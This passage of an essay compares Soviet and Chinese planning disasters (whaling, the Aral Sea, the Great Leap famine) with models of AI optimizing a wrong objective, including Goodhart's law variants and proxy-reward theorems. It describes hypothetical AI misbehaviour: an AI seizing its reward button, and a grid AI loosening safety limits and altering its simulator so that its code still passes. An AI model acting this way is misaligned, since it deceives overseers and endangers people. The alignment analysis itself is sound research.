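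The government most clearly accepted harm to villagers when it gave the cities priority for food. When it began to respond to the famine in the summer of 1960, it cut urban rations, but usually not below subsistence. Ó Gráda cites figures from Anhui, the province that lost the largest share of its population, where the death rate rose by 260% in urban areas and almost eightfold in rural ones. The government may not have known how many villagers would die, but it had decided in advance that they would go short before city residents if there was not enough food.

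The leaders also knew the risk in general terms. In 1957 Mao warned Party members not to repeat "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain, which he thought had turned Soviet peasants against their government. The "first commandment" for rural officials under Stalin was to fill their quotas whatever the harvest, according to Bernstein's *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants*. Average food supplies in Ukraine during the Soviet famine also appear to have been above the survival level. The most conservative estimates that Meng and colleagues cite put them at about 1,671 calories per person per day.

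A planner who cannot forecast a harvest can still leave a margin for bad years by collecting less grain. In the two-region example, a state that knows harvests sometimes fall by a quarter could set its quotas at 35 and 5 every year. Nobody would starve in a bad year, and the villages would have grain to spare in a good one.

The Chinese government did roughly this after the famine. It kept its system of advance quotas largely unchanged, but reduced its share of the harvest from a peak of almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965. Harvests per person later fell by 5 to 10% several times without causing a famine.

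## State programmes that met their targets and did great damage

The Chinese government wanted more grain and ended up with less, so the famine is an awkward precedent for an agent that is good at achieving its goals. Showing the danger of optimization requires cases in which a state set a narrow target, understood fairly well how to reach it, reached it, and destroyed something valuable in the process. Soviet whaling and the irrigation that drained the Aral Sea are probably the best candidates.

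### Whaling for gross weight

Until 1948 one Soviet factory ship, which processed whales at sea, worked in the North Pacific with three catcher boats. They killed between 204 and 553 whales a year. After the Second World War the Soviet Union was desperately short of fats and oil, and in 1946 it sent a second factory ship, the Slava, to the Antarctic. It added five more fleets between 1959 and 1963.

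The Soviet Union had also signed the 1946 whaling convention, which set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC) to limit catches. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) estimates that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and hid nearly 179,000 of them from the commission. In the Antarctic they killed 48,721 humpbacks but reported 2,710. They also killed 3,368 southern right whales, which no country was allowed to hunt, and reported 4.

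The fleets did this mainly to meet production targets. As Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2011) explain in *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, a crew that met its monthly target earned a bonus of 25% of its salary, and one that beat it by 20% earned 60%. Captains who fell short risked demotion. In some years the new target equalled the previous catch, so a crew had to kill more whales each year to earn the same bonus. The Sovetskaya Rossiya fleet beat its target by 10.4% in the 1961–62 season. The ministry then raised the target by 7.5%, and the fleet beat the new one by 11.5%.

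Whales cannot keep up with a target that rises like this. In a standard model of a wild population, $N$ whales add

$$r\,N\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

to their number each year, where $K$ is the number the ocean can support and $r$ is the growth rate when whales are few. The largest catch they can replace is $rK/4$, which they reach at half of $K$. If $r$ is 10% and $K$ is 100,000, probably generous figures for the humpbacks south of Australia and New Zealand, that is 2,500 whales a year. Two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in Antarctic waters in the two seasons from 1959 to 1961. Shore stations in Australia and New Zealand soon had to close for lack of whales.

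The main target was also a poor measure of anything useful. The fisheries ministry judged whaling, like fishing, by the total weight of the catch. This works fairly well for fish, because most of a fish ends up as product. But whalers discarded much of each whale, and a carcass that had rotted on the way to the factory ship still counted in full. In 1961–62 the Sovetskaya Rossiya produced about 39,000 tons of blubber, meat, liver and bone meal, or 27% of the catch weight it recorded. Some of the difference is water lost in processing, but Homans (2013), in *The Vanishing*, cites a fleet biologist's estimate that Soviet crews used barely 30% of the whales they caught, while Japanese crews used 90%.

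Individual products had targets too, but crews could miss those and still succeed. In 1964 the Dalniy Vostok fleet recorded 116% of its target for gross weight. It made only 81% of the planned edible blubber but 333% of the planned top-grade industrial blubber, perhaps because much of the blubber had spoiled. The fleet did exceed its target for frozen meat for people.

### What the ministry knew about the whales

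Chinese planners in 1959 were working from false harvest figures, but the Soviet fisheries ministry had access to the true catches. Whaling crews filled in a "whale passport" for every animal they killed. Some internal reports overstated the catch of certain species, but the fleets kept true records for the ministry and routinely sent false ones abroad. In the North Pacific, they killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. In response, the IWC tried to protect males by lowering the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres, which encouraged whalers to kill even more females.

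Soviet scientists also told the ministry that whales were disappearing. According to *The Soviets Hunted Whales to the Brink of Extinction* (Jones, 2022), the government announced in 1956 that it would build seven new factory ships. Its own whale scientists argued that whales were close to extinction and that the industry should shrink drastically. The ministry built five of the ships anyway. Alfred Berzin, the biologist behind the 30% estimate, sailed on one of them and reported after its first season that the humpbacks off Australia and New Zealand were almost completely gone.

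In the mid-1960s several scientists complained directly to the fisheries minister, Aleksandr Ishkov. According to Homans, one of them warned that their grandchildren would live in a world without whales. Ishkov is said to have replied, "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job." The story is second-hand, but it fits what the ministry did. In his memoir *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (2008), Berzin suspects that officials never read most of the scientists' secret reports. If he is right, some officials didn't know the truth but could have learned it from those reports.

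According to inspectors' reports from 1968, the Dalniy Vostok whaling fleet received two telegrams at once. One, from a deputy minister, objected to the killing of undersized whales. The other suggested that the fleet add 12,000 tons to its target. The inspectors took the first telegram seriously and warned the captains, who then caught nothing for three days. The ministry later told the inspectors to help the fleet meet its target, and the illegal killing resumed. The inspectors received the same production bonuses as the whalers, so they too had a reason to give way.

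The ministry therefore aimed for output, whether or not it was legal or sustainable, and accurate reports did not change its decisions. On this point, whaling fits the optimization reading better than anything in the Great Leap does.

Defenders of the incompetence reading can answer that Soviet whaling as a whole was foolish. The Soviet Union had little use for much of what it caught, and Jones doubts that whaling was ever profitable. Ivashchenko and Clapham found internal reports suggesting that the big fleets made money while catches were high, but warn that profit is hard to define in an economy where the state set the prices. If the state wanted useful goods at a reasonable cost, it probably did badly. But the people making the decisions were good at what they were trying to do, which was to meet an annual target for weight.

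The Soviet whaling fleets met their targets only for a while. In 1966 the Dalniy Vostok fleet missed its target even though 73% of its catch broke the rules. A planner who wanted the most tonnage over fifty years would have left far more whales alive to breed. The damage therefore came from an objective that was short-term as well as narrow.

Even a planner with a long horizon and perfect knowledge might have killed all the whales. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that exterminating a species can be the most profitable policy for its sole owner. A whale population grows by at most $r$ a year. If the owner can earn more than $r$ elsewhere, and even the last whales are worth more than they cost to catch, the owner makes more money by killing them all and investing the proceeds. Soviet whalers also had rivals, which gave them another reason to hurry. Dmitri Tormosov, a scientist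 who worked on the fleets, told Homans that the aim was to get the country's share before the whales were gone, and that nobody intended the industry to last long.

Some species have since recovered well. Homans reports more than 42,000 humpbacks in the Antarctic. But Soviet whalers probably killed most of the right whales that remained in the eastern North Pacific, where a 2011 estimate put the population at about 30.

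### The Aral Sea

In 1960 the Aral Sea, in Soviet Central Asia, was the fourth-largest lake in the world. It has no outlet, and two rivers, the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya, supplied nearly all its water. Soviet planners diverted more and more of that water to irrigate crops, especially cotton. *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (Micklin, 1988) reports that irrigated land in the basin grew from about 5 million hectares in 1960 to 7.6 million in 1987. By then the lake had lost 40% of its area and 66% of its water.

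Anyone with the river data could have predicted roughly how far it would shrink. Such a lake keeps a constant size when the water flowing in equals the water it loses to evaporation, after subtracting rainfall. If it loses a depth $n$ each year and receives a volume $Q$, its area settles at

$$A = \frac{Q}{n}.$$

Micklin's figures for 1926 to 1960 imply that $n$ was about 0.85 metres. The rivers then delivered 55 cubic kilometres a year, enough to sustain a lake of about 65,000 square kilometres, which is close to its real size. Between 1970 and 1985 they delivered an average of 16 cubic kilometres a year, enough for only about 19,000 square kilometres. The lake was still much larger than that in 1987 because a lake that size takes decades to shrink.

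During preparations for the expansion in the 1950s and 1960s, experts predicted that irrigation would greatly shrink the lake, and some of them considered this a good trade. They compared the income from irrigated farming with the lake's tangible economic benefits, such as fish, and concluded that a cubic meter of river water was worth far more in a field than in the lake. They thought it desirable for farms and other users to take all the inflow and leave only a pool of brine.

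This resembles the earlier toy model of meals and customer satisfaction. The objective assigned the lake some value, but each unit of water was always worth more elsewhere, so the best plan on paper sent the lake no water.

The programme worked by the planners' own measure. *Asia's Environments* (2021) also concludes that the strategy increased output. Soviet production of raw cotton rose from about 4.3 million tons in 1960 to an official figure of almost 10 million in 1980. Investigators later discovered that officials in Uzbekistan, the main cotton republic, had invented hundreds of thousands of tons a year. Even with a generous allowance for this fraud, output roughly doubled.

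### Harms the planners dismissed

The planners were much less accurate about the effects of the lake's shrinking. Some scientists claimed that the lake barely affected the climate beyond its shores. They also expected little trouble from salt, because they thought the first salts to settle on the exposed bed would be calcium compounds, which do little harm to plants, and the more toxic sodium salts would later form a hard crust that the wind could not move. Some optimists even suggested farming the dry lake bed. A few scientists warned of serious damage, but the planners ignored them.

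The crust did not form. Satellites detected major salt and dust storms from 1975, and Soviet scientists estimated that wind was carrying 43 million tons of salt a year onto the surrounding land. Summers became hotter and winters colder. The growing season in the northern Amu Darya delta shortened by about ten days, which forced cotton plantations to switch to rice, so the planners' mistakes also reduced cotton production there.

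Fishermen caught 48,000 tons of fish in the lake in 1957, but by the early 1980s 20 of its 24 native fish species had disappeared and the commercial catch was zero. About 60,000 jobs connected with fishing were lost. Drinking water in the deltas became scarcer and dirtier, and Soviet writers blamed it for rising rates of intestinal illness, especially among children, and of throat cancer. These reports do not separate the effects of the shrinking lake from those of the pesticides and herbicides that ran off the cotton fields.

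Resources' *The Disappearing Aral Sea* likewise finds that planners expected to harm the lake but failed to anticipate other consequences. The original decision therefore partly supports both readings. The planners knowingly accepted the loss of the lake and its fishery, and better information would not have saved either, but they did not foresee the salt storms, the change in climate or the illness.

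It is hard to say whether the planners would have stopped if they had foreseen all the damage. A 1983 estimate put the damage along the lower Amu Darya at 93 million rubles a year, while a popular article a few years later gave 1.5 to 2 billion for the whole region. A planner who counted only rubles would probably have gone ahead at the lower figure, but might have decided differently at the higher one.

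What they did after the evidence arrived is more informative. In 1975 an official commission concluded that at current rates of irrigation the lake would shrink to a small, very salty remnant, according to EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area*. Its milder forecast for 1990 assumed improvements in irrigation that the government did not carry out. The storms began to appear on satellite images in the same year. Planners nevertheless kept adding cotton land well into the 1980s, and the flow into the lake fell to between 2 and 5 cubic kilometres a year, as the World Bank reports in *Did the Desire for Cotton Self Sufficiency Lead to the Aral Sea Environmental Disaster?*

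They had some excuse by then, because nearly 40 million people lived in the region and more than 90% of its harvest came from irrigated land. Cutting off the water would have caused a disaster of its own. The government cut water use per hectare by about a quarter between 1980 and 1987, but it also expanded the irrigated area. A government that gave much weight to the lake or the people around it would have been reluctant to do that.

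### The Ryazan meat campaign

In 1957 Khrushchev promised that the Soviet Union would soon produce as much meat, milk and butter per person as the United States. In January 1959 Aleksei Larionov, the Party leader in the Ryazan region southeast of Moscow, publicly pledged to triple the region's meat deliveries to 150,000 tons that year. Farms slaughtered young animals, dairy cows and breeding stock. Officials also took animals from private households and bought livestock in neighbouring regions with money meant for other things.

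In December they announced they had met the target, and Larionov received one of the country's highest honours. Part of the total was probably fictitious. In 1960 the region could deliver only about 30,000 tons because it had destroyed so much of its herd, and Larionov reportedly killed himself that autumn.

Larionov almost certainly knew that slaughtering cows would leave fewer calves. Like the whaling captains, he used up a breeding population to meet that year's target, but cattle ran out much faster than whales. Khrushchev, however, seems to have been misled by the results into believing that Ryazan had found a way to produce more meat.

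### The cases compared

The table applies the three tests to these programmes and the earlier ones.

| Case | Did the target quantity rise? | Would the truth have changed the decision? | Did the target produce the false belief? | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow campaign | No, grain fell | Yes, Mao reversed it | Mostly not | Incompetence |
| Vernalization | Barely | Yes for local officials, doubtful for Stalin | Partly | Mostly incompetence |
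| Backyard steel | Yes in tons, much less in usable steel | Unclear | Partly | Mixed |
| Grain procurement, 1959 | Yes, though the harvest fell | Not at Lushan, partly in late 1960 | Largely | Mixed |
| Soviet whaling | Yes, until whales ran short | No | No, the ministry had largely true figures | Optimization |
| Aral Sea | Yes | Not for the lake, unclear for salt and illness | Mostly not | Mostly optimization |
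| Ryazan | For one year, partly on paper | Not for Larionov, probably for Khrushchev | Yes, in Moscow | Mixed |

The cases that best fit the optimization reading did most of their damage to animals and the environment, while the Great Leap Forward, which killed tens of millions of people, fits it only partly. One possible reason is that a narrow objective can do the most damage when the thing it destroys contributes little to the target. A government that starves its farmers soon harvests less grain, but it can kill whales or drain a lake for years before its output suffers.

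### Unchecked power as a third explanation

Neither reading pays much attention to why nobody stopped these programmes. The political scientist James Scott put that question at the centre of *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which examines Soviet collectivization, forced resettlement in Tanzania and other failed schemes. He argues that the worst disasters combine four conditions:

1. The state simplifies society and nature so that officials can count and rearrange them.
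2. Its leaders have great confidence that they can redesign both scientifically.
3. It is willing and able to use force to carry out the design.
4. The people affected are too weak to resist.

Scott regards the first two as common in modern states and often harmless, but he thinks they become lethal when combined with force and a population that cannot push back. On this view, the planners' beliefs and goals matter less than whether anyone could have said no. Democratic governments also hold false beliefs and set crude targets, but farmers who can sue, strike, vote or leave usually force a change before millions die.

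Amartya Sen made a narrower claim that is easier to check: no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. The government learns from newspapers that people are hungry, and elections give it a reason to care. This would address both ignorance and indifference, so Sen's argument does not depend on which of them was to blame in China.

Critics have questioned some of Sen's cases. Hunger killed people in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967 and in Niger in 2005, when both had elected governments, though writers disagree about whether either crisis was a substantial famine. Sen recognized that democracy does less about hardship that never becomes news. In a 1989 book, he and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was enough above China's to cause more deaths every eight years or so than the Great Leap famine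 had.

China after 1961 is further evidence against the view that unchecked power was the main cause. The Party still had sole control, but it took a much smaller share of the harvest, and later bad harvests did not lead to famine. The Party's power made the Great Leap famine possible, but a change of policy was enough to prevent another.

Whaling is also hard to explain by dictatorship alone. Democracies had badly depleted the whales before the Soviet fleets expanded, and a free press and elections did little to prevent it. Ivashchenko and Clapham describe how Dutch scientists refused for years to accept any evidence of decline. In 1958, a year after the IWC had recorded that fin whales were becoming seriously depleted, the Dutch commissioner proposed raising the catch limit. Kraikovski (2025), in *A Review of Ryan Tucker Jones, Red Leviathan*, notes that the Soviet Union killed fewer whales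 overall than many other countries did.

A democracy also drained a lake. Los Angeles began diverting the Owens River in 1913, and by the mid-1920s Owens Lake was almost dry. Its bed became one of the worst sources of dust pollution in the United States. Local residents had protested and even dynamited the aqueduct, but the city had far more voters. Legal checks did help, but it took several decades for regulators to force Los Angeles to control the dust.

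These examples suggest a narrower version of the explanation, in which the damage depends mainly on whether the people harmed can stop it. Peasants in a commune could not, and neither could the fishing towns around the Aral Sea. This is more a part of the optimization reading than a rival to it, because that reading already assumes that a state forced its objective on people who could not refuse. But it conflicts with any version of that reading in which a bad objective is dangerous regardless of the agent's power. Soviet whalers also had production targets in the 1930s, but with three catcher boats they could not do much damage.

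The best evidence would come from a programme that kept the same objective but faced a new check. In 1972 the IWC required foreign observers on whaling ships, and large-scale illegal Soviet catches stopped. But Berzin thought the catches stopped because there were hardly any whales left, and the Soviet Union got round the rule by taking Japanese observers who were willing to ignore violations.

Soviet plans to send Siberian river water to Central Asia are another partial test. Scientists and Russian writers attacked the project publicly, and the government cancelled it in August 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, also considered it a poor investment, so the criticism may not have been the deciding factor.

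### The problem of choosing only disasters

All these cases are well known because they went badly, which makes them poor evidence about how often narrow targets lead to disaster. Suppose a historian studies ten Soviet disasters and finds a production target behind every one. How much that finding counts against targets depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{target} \mid \text{disaster})}{P(\text{target} \mid \text{no disaster})}.$$

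Soviet planners set targets for practically every industry, so the denominator is also close to 1, and we learn almost nothing from the finding. The same objection applies to Scott's conditions. Nobody lists the Soviet campaign against smallpox as a warning, though it had a narrow goal and very little tolerance for refusal. It used compulsory vaccination to eliminate the disease within Soviet borders by the late 1930s and saved a great many lives.

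Soviet whaling shows that an organization can have accurate reports of the damage it is doing and continue because the damage does not count against its target. Estimating how common this is would require sampling state programmes without knowing how they turned out, then counting the disasters.

None of these programmes came close to destroying a society. If the Chinese famine killed 30 million people, that was less than 5% of the population, which was growing again within a few years. The population around the Aral Sea grew by about 2.7% a year in the 1980s. In each case the state depended on the people it was harming or the resource it was using up, and shortages eventually forced it to slow down or change course. An agent that could reach its target without workers, taxpayers or soldiers would not face that limit, but no government has ever been able to do that.

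## What a more accurate model does for a planner with the wrong objective

None of these governments combined an accurate understanding of its country, a wrong objective and the ability to do without the people it harmed. An AI might combine all three. Nobody has built such an AI, so arguments about it rely heavily on mathematical models. These models are mainly relevant to the conceptual premise of the optimization reading, that an agent with a wrong objective does more harm as its beliefs become more accurate.

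### Grain and health

Suppose the people of a country care about grain, $g$, and health, $h$, and both start at 50. Grain is little use to the sick and health is little use to the starving, so the true value of the situation is $g \times h$, which starts at 2,500. A planner can move $c$ units of resources from health to grain, for example by sending nurses to work in the fields. If the planner understands farming, each unit taken from health becomes a unit of grain, and the value is

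$$(50 + c)(50 - c) = 2500 - c^2.$$

A deluded planner moves the same resources into a method that doesn't work, such as crowding the wheat. Health falls but grain never rises, so the value is

$$50\,(50 - c) = 2500 - 50c.$$

| Units moved | Grain, accurate planner | Value, accurate planner | Grain, deluded planner | Value, deluded planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2,500 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 60 | 2,400 | 50 | 2,000 |
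| 25 | 75 | 1,875 | 50 | 1,250 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The incompetence reading is right that, for the same number of units, the deluded planner does more harm than the accurate one at every point until both reach zero. After 10 units, the deluded planner has destroyed 500 units of value and the accurate planner only 100.

But if both planners want only grain, the deluded one has a reason to stop after 10 units, when it weighs the harvest and finds no extra grain. The accurate planner's grain keeps rising, so it carries on until health and value are both zero. By the 23rd unit it has done more damage than the deluded planner who stopped at 10.

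This comparison assumes that the deluded planner sees the real harvest. If officials tell it that grain is rising, it will continue to the end, as the accurate planner would, and do more harm than the accurate planner along the way. China in 1958 and 1959 was closer to this case. So accurate beliefs make a planner with the wrong objective more dangerous than a deluded one that discovers its mistake, but not more dangerous than one that never does.

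A more accurate model helps a planner that has the right objective. Suppose a planner wants to maximize $g \times h$ but wrongly believes that each unit taken from health yields three units of grain. It expects moving $c$ units to produce a value of $(50+3c)(50-c)$, which is highest at about 17 units. If the grain never comes, moving 17 units reduces the true value to 1,650. A planner with the same objective and accurate beliefs would move nothing.

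The example also assumes that grain does not depend on health. In China it did, because starving people could not work properly. Suppose each unit of health left this year produces $k$ units of grain next year. A planner who adds up the two harvests wants to maximize

$$(50 + c) + k\,(50 - c).$$

If $k$ is greater than 1, the accurate planner moves nothing, which protects people's health even though the planner doesn't care about their health. A planner that didn't know about $k$ would do far more damage. If machines took over the farm work and $k$ fell below 1, the accurate planner would move everything.

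### Four ways a measure can fail

The planners discussed so far wanted either grain or the true value, but many planners want one thing and use something else as evidence of it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimization can break the link between a measure and a goal. More accurate beliefs help with all four if the planner wants the goal, but may not help at all if the planner wants the measure.

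In the *regressional* form, the measure is the goal plus some random error, so the option with the highest score tends to have a positive error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an example in which the goal $y$ is usually within a unit or two of zero, and the measure is equally likely to be $y + 10$ or $y - 10$. Suppose one option measures 11 and another measures −8. The first almost certainly has a $y$ of 1, since 21 is practically impossible, and the second almost certainly has a $y$ of 2. An agent that wants a high $y$ and knows how the measure works picks the second option, but an agent that wants a high measure picks the first, however well it understands the error.

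Statisticians call this kind of correction a Bayesian estimate. It usually works less well than in this example. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional form "cannot be avoided", because an inexact measure always diverges from the goal somewhere. A Bayesian estimate stops the agent from expecting too much of its choice, but it cannot supply information that the measure lacks. It also relies on the agent's assumptions about the error being roughly right. An author of *Embedded Agency* later withdrew the claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats this form, in the essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*

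In the *extremal* form, the link holds under ordinary conditions and breaks at extremes. Ploughing a little deeper than usual can help roots, but digging down a metre buries the fertile soil. An agent that wants grain and understands soil will stop in time. But a powerful agent searches through a huge number of plans, and some will look good only because of a gap in its knowledge. *Embedded Agency* questions whether anyone could trust an agent's beliefs to judge plans that the agent picked because they looked good by those same beliefs.

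In the *causal* form, the agent changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal, like someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that the problem goes away if the agent only selects among situations without intervening in them. Someone who picks days with many umbrellas does get rainier days. The officials in Huanjiang intervened by moving ripe rice into one plot, which raised that plot's yield without adding to the harvest.

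Manheim and Garrabrant note that this form can occur without uncertainty or misunderstanding. A teacher who rewrites the grades knows what has happened, and the grades still become useless as a measure of learning. But a teacher who only wanted pupils to learn, and understood that grades don't cause learning, would have no reason to rewrite them.

In the *adversarial* form, other agents with their own goals manipulate the measure, as county officials did with harvest reports. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India encouraged people to breed cobras by paying for dead ones. Understanding the other agents' motives helps the planner, but it may not reveal which of them is lying, and they can learn too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when AI systems pursue a learned reward too hard, but it says its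 results probably don't capture this form because its models were too weak to carry out such strategies.

| Form | How the link breaks | What an agent that wants the goal can do | What an agent that wants the measure does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly luck | Discount them, though some error remains | Takes the highest score |
| Extremal | The usual relationship fails at extremes | Stop in time, if it knows where the relationship fails | Goes to the extreme |
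| Causal | Changing the measure leaves the goal unchanged | Act on what causes the goal | Raises the measure in the easiest way |
| Adversarial | Others manipulate the measure | Check and discount reports, and sometimes still be fooled | Accepts the manipulation or joins in |

The optimists are mostly right, then, about an agent that wants the goal. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* similarly describes the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law as over-optimization mistakes that should be avoidable.

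An agent whose goal is the measure itself makes no mistake by pursuing it. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect by the goal the optimizer intends, so strictly speaking such an agent never suffers one. The people who chose the measure bear the loss.

*Embedded Agency* gives the example of programmers who press a button to reward an AI whenever they like what it does. If the AI's objective is to maximize the reward signal, it does better by taking control of the button than by pleasing the programmers. A less capable AI might never find this plan, or might fail to carry it out. The programmers could instead have the AI use its current reward function to evaluate the expected results of each plan. A plan to tamper with that function would then usually score badly, because the original function would be doing the scoring. But the programmers would still have to get the function right,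 or find a way for the AI to learn it.

### An objective that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more general version of the grain example. In its model, the world has $L$ attributes that people care about, and their utility $U(s)$ rises with each one. Resources are limited by the constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with each attribute, so once resources run out, one attribute can increase only if another falls. The designer gives a robot a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

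They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. This is why health falls to zero in the grain example.

That outcome might be tolerable if the minimum is not very bad. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any level $u$ that one cares to name. At least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the set of states

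$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0,\; U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

must be compact for every $u$. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This is likely when each extra unit of something is worth less than the last, or costs more.

The condition would fail if people valued grain and health by their sum, $g + h$, because the planner could turn all the health into grain and the total would stay at 100. But people would then have to be willing to trade health for grain at the same rate however ill they became.

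Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising income, the quality of users' interactions, variety and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only income and interaction quality. Suppose these two start at 1 while variety and well-being start at 7, which gives a utility of 16. As the system raises the first two equally and lowers the other two equally, utility rises to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when variety and well-being reach zero. Someone who checked only the early results would conclude that the proxy was working well.

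The theorem assumes that the robot has enough power and understanding to raise the proxy as far as it can go. A deluded robot whose methods did not work would not meet it. The theorem therefore describes the end of a successful optimization, but does not show whether or when a real system would get there.

The model also suggests remedies. If the robot holds every attribute missing from the proxy at its present value, a rise in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But the robot would have to know which attributes to hold fixed. People could also revise the proxy at intervals or switch the robot off. In the worst case, the robot gives up a huge amount of a missing attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so people should switch it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing, they can keep updating the proxy to the attributes that currently matter most, each time before the robot pursues the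 old one too far.

This only works if the robot lets people change its proxy and changes the world slowly compared with how quickly they react. The Great Leap failed the second condition because the government fixed its grain quotas before the harvest and could not easily lower them when the crop fell short.

An objective that is nearly right can still lead an agent away from the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a proxy that gives a small reward for something useful only as a means. Suppose an agent earns 1,000 points for reaching the real goal but then has to wait about 1,000 steps before it can try again, so it averages about 1 point per step. If the designer also gives it 50 points for every step it spends at the means, it earns far more by staying there and never reaching the goal.

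### How much a safe objective has to specify

Marklund and colleagues come closest to proving the conceptual premise of the optimization reading. In their model, a designer's true preferences over outcomes are a reward function $r^*$ with values between −1 and 1. The designer cannot write $r^*$ down exactly, so the agent receives a proxy, $\hat r$. The agent learns exactly how the world works, then chooses the course of action with the highest expected proxy reward.

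They define catastrophe against two benchmarks. The *contemporary value*, $V_0$, is the best expected result from an agent with no information about the world or about what the designer wants. A humanoid robot running an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value*, $\bar V$, is the best expected result when a fully informed agent pursues an objective chosen without any information about what the designer wants. If that objective were a random function of the robot's camera images, a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to produce the images that score highest.

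In the cases they have in mind, $\bar V$ is close to zero and $V_0$ is well above it. They call a result catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward that the primordial agent obtains.

Their main theorem states how much information the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. If the agent's expected result is at least $V^\dagger$, then

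$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

The left side is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the designer's true preferences. On the right, each outcome has a probability that an agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the ways the world might be, and $p$ is the highest of these averages. The other factor measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability $V^\dagger$ differs from one that lands heads with probability $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$. It is large when an objective chosen blindly would almost never lead to a safe outcome.

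A simplified version explains why the two factors multiply. All outcomes are sorted at random into $1/p$ groups, only one of which will turn out to be possible. The designer has to write the proxy before knowing which group that is. The agent later discovers the possible group and picks the outcome in it with the highest proxy reward. To be safe, the proxy therefore has to rank a good outcome highest in most of the groups. Knowing which outcomes are good in one group doesn't help identify the good ones in another, so the designer has to supply information about each group.

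Suppose $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, so the second factor is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. If $p$ is one in a billion, it needs at least 500 megabytes. Developers already train models on far more text, although only some of it carries information about what people want.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. In their view, a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, and a designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured either quantity, so the theorem establishes that a minimum exists but not that a designer couldn't meet it.

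Their example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because the grid shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An AI that did not understand the grid would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

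They also prove that an agent with limited capability can do better than one with none, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". The agent begins with a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly it moves away from them in search of proxy reward. For any number of bits the designer can supply, some proxy of that size and some $\lambda$ above zero give an expected result better than $V_0$, provided only that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. But the proof does not show a designer how to find the right $\lambda$.

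One practical way to limit optimization is a *quantilizer*, which *Embedded Agency* describes. It chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction $f$ of a trusted set of actions instead of taking the one with the best score. If the scores across the whole set are wrong by at most $c$ on average, the expected overestimate of the chosen action is at most $c/f$. With $c = 0.02$, that limit is 2 units when choosing from the top 1% and 20 when choosing from the top 0.1%. Someone still has to supply the trusted set and estimate $c$, and a quantilizer has no particular incentive to build the same restraint into any successor it creates.

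### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem compares a fully informed agent with one that has no information and therefore does little of anything. Mao, however, had false beliefs and a state that could carry out his orders across a whole country. The theorem gives a reason to fear a fully informed agent more than an inert one, but it doesn't imply that better agronomy would have made the Great Leap worse.

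The theorem also applies only to objectives that judge an agent by outcomes. Designers can instead reward particular actions, for example by training an AI to imitate what people do. The theorem then doesn't apply, but designers lose the main attraction of an outcome-based objective, which is that people can ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. Many AI systems also stop learning before their release and then no longer explicitly maximize a reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such systems might still behave as if they did.

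The assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes is harder to accept, because it means that someone who learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about an almost identical one. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. The formula stays the same, except that $p$ now measures how attainable a whole group is. They argue that similar outcomes are usually possible or impossible together, so grouping them hardly changes $p$.

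This seems plausible for narrow groups, such as software logs that differ in one line, but less so for broad ones. "Everyone is alive and free" covers countless outcomes, and a very capable agent could almost certainly bring about one of them. If that counted as a single group, $p$ would be close to 1 and the required information could shrink to a few bits. But the outcomes in such a broad group are not equally good, and the model assumes that the agent already knows where the groups' boundaries are, when explaining to an AI what counts as "free" may take most of the effort.

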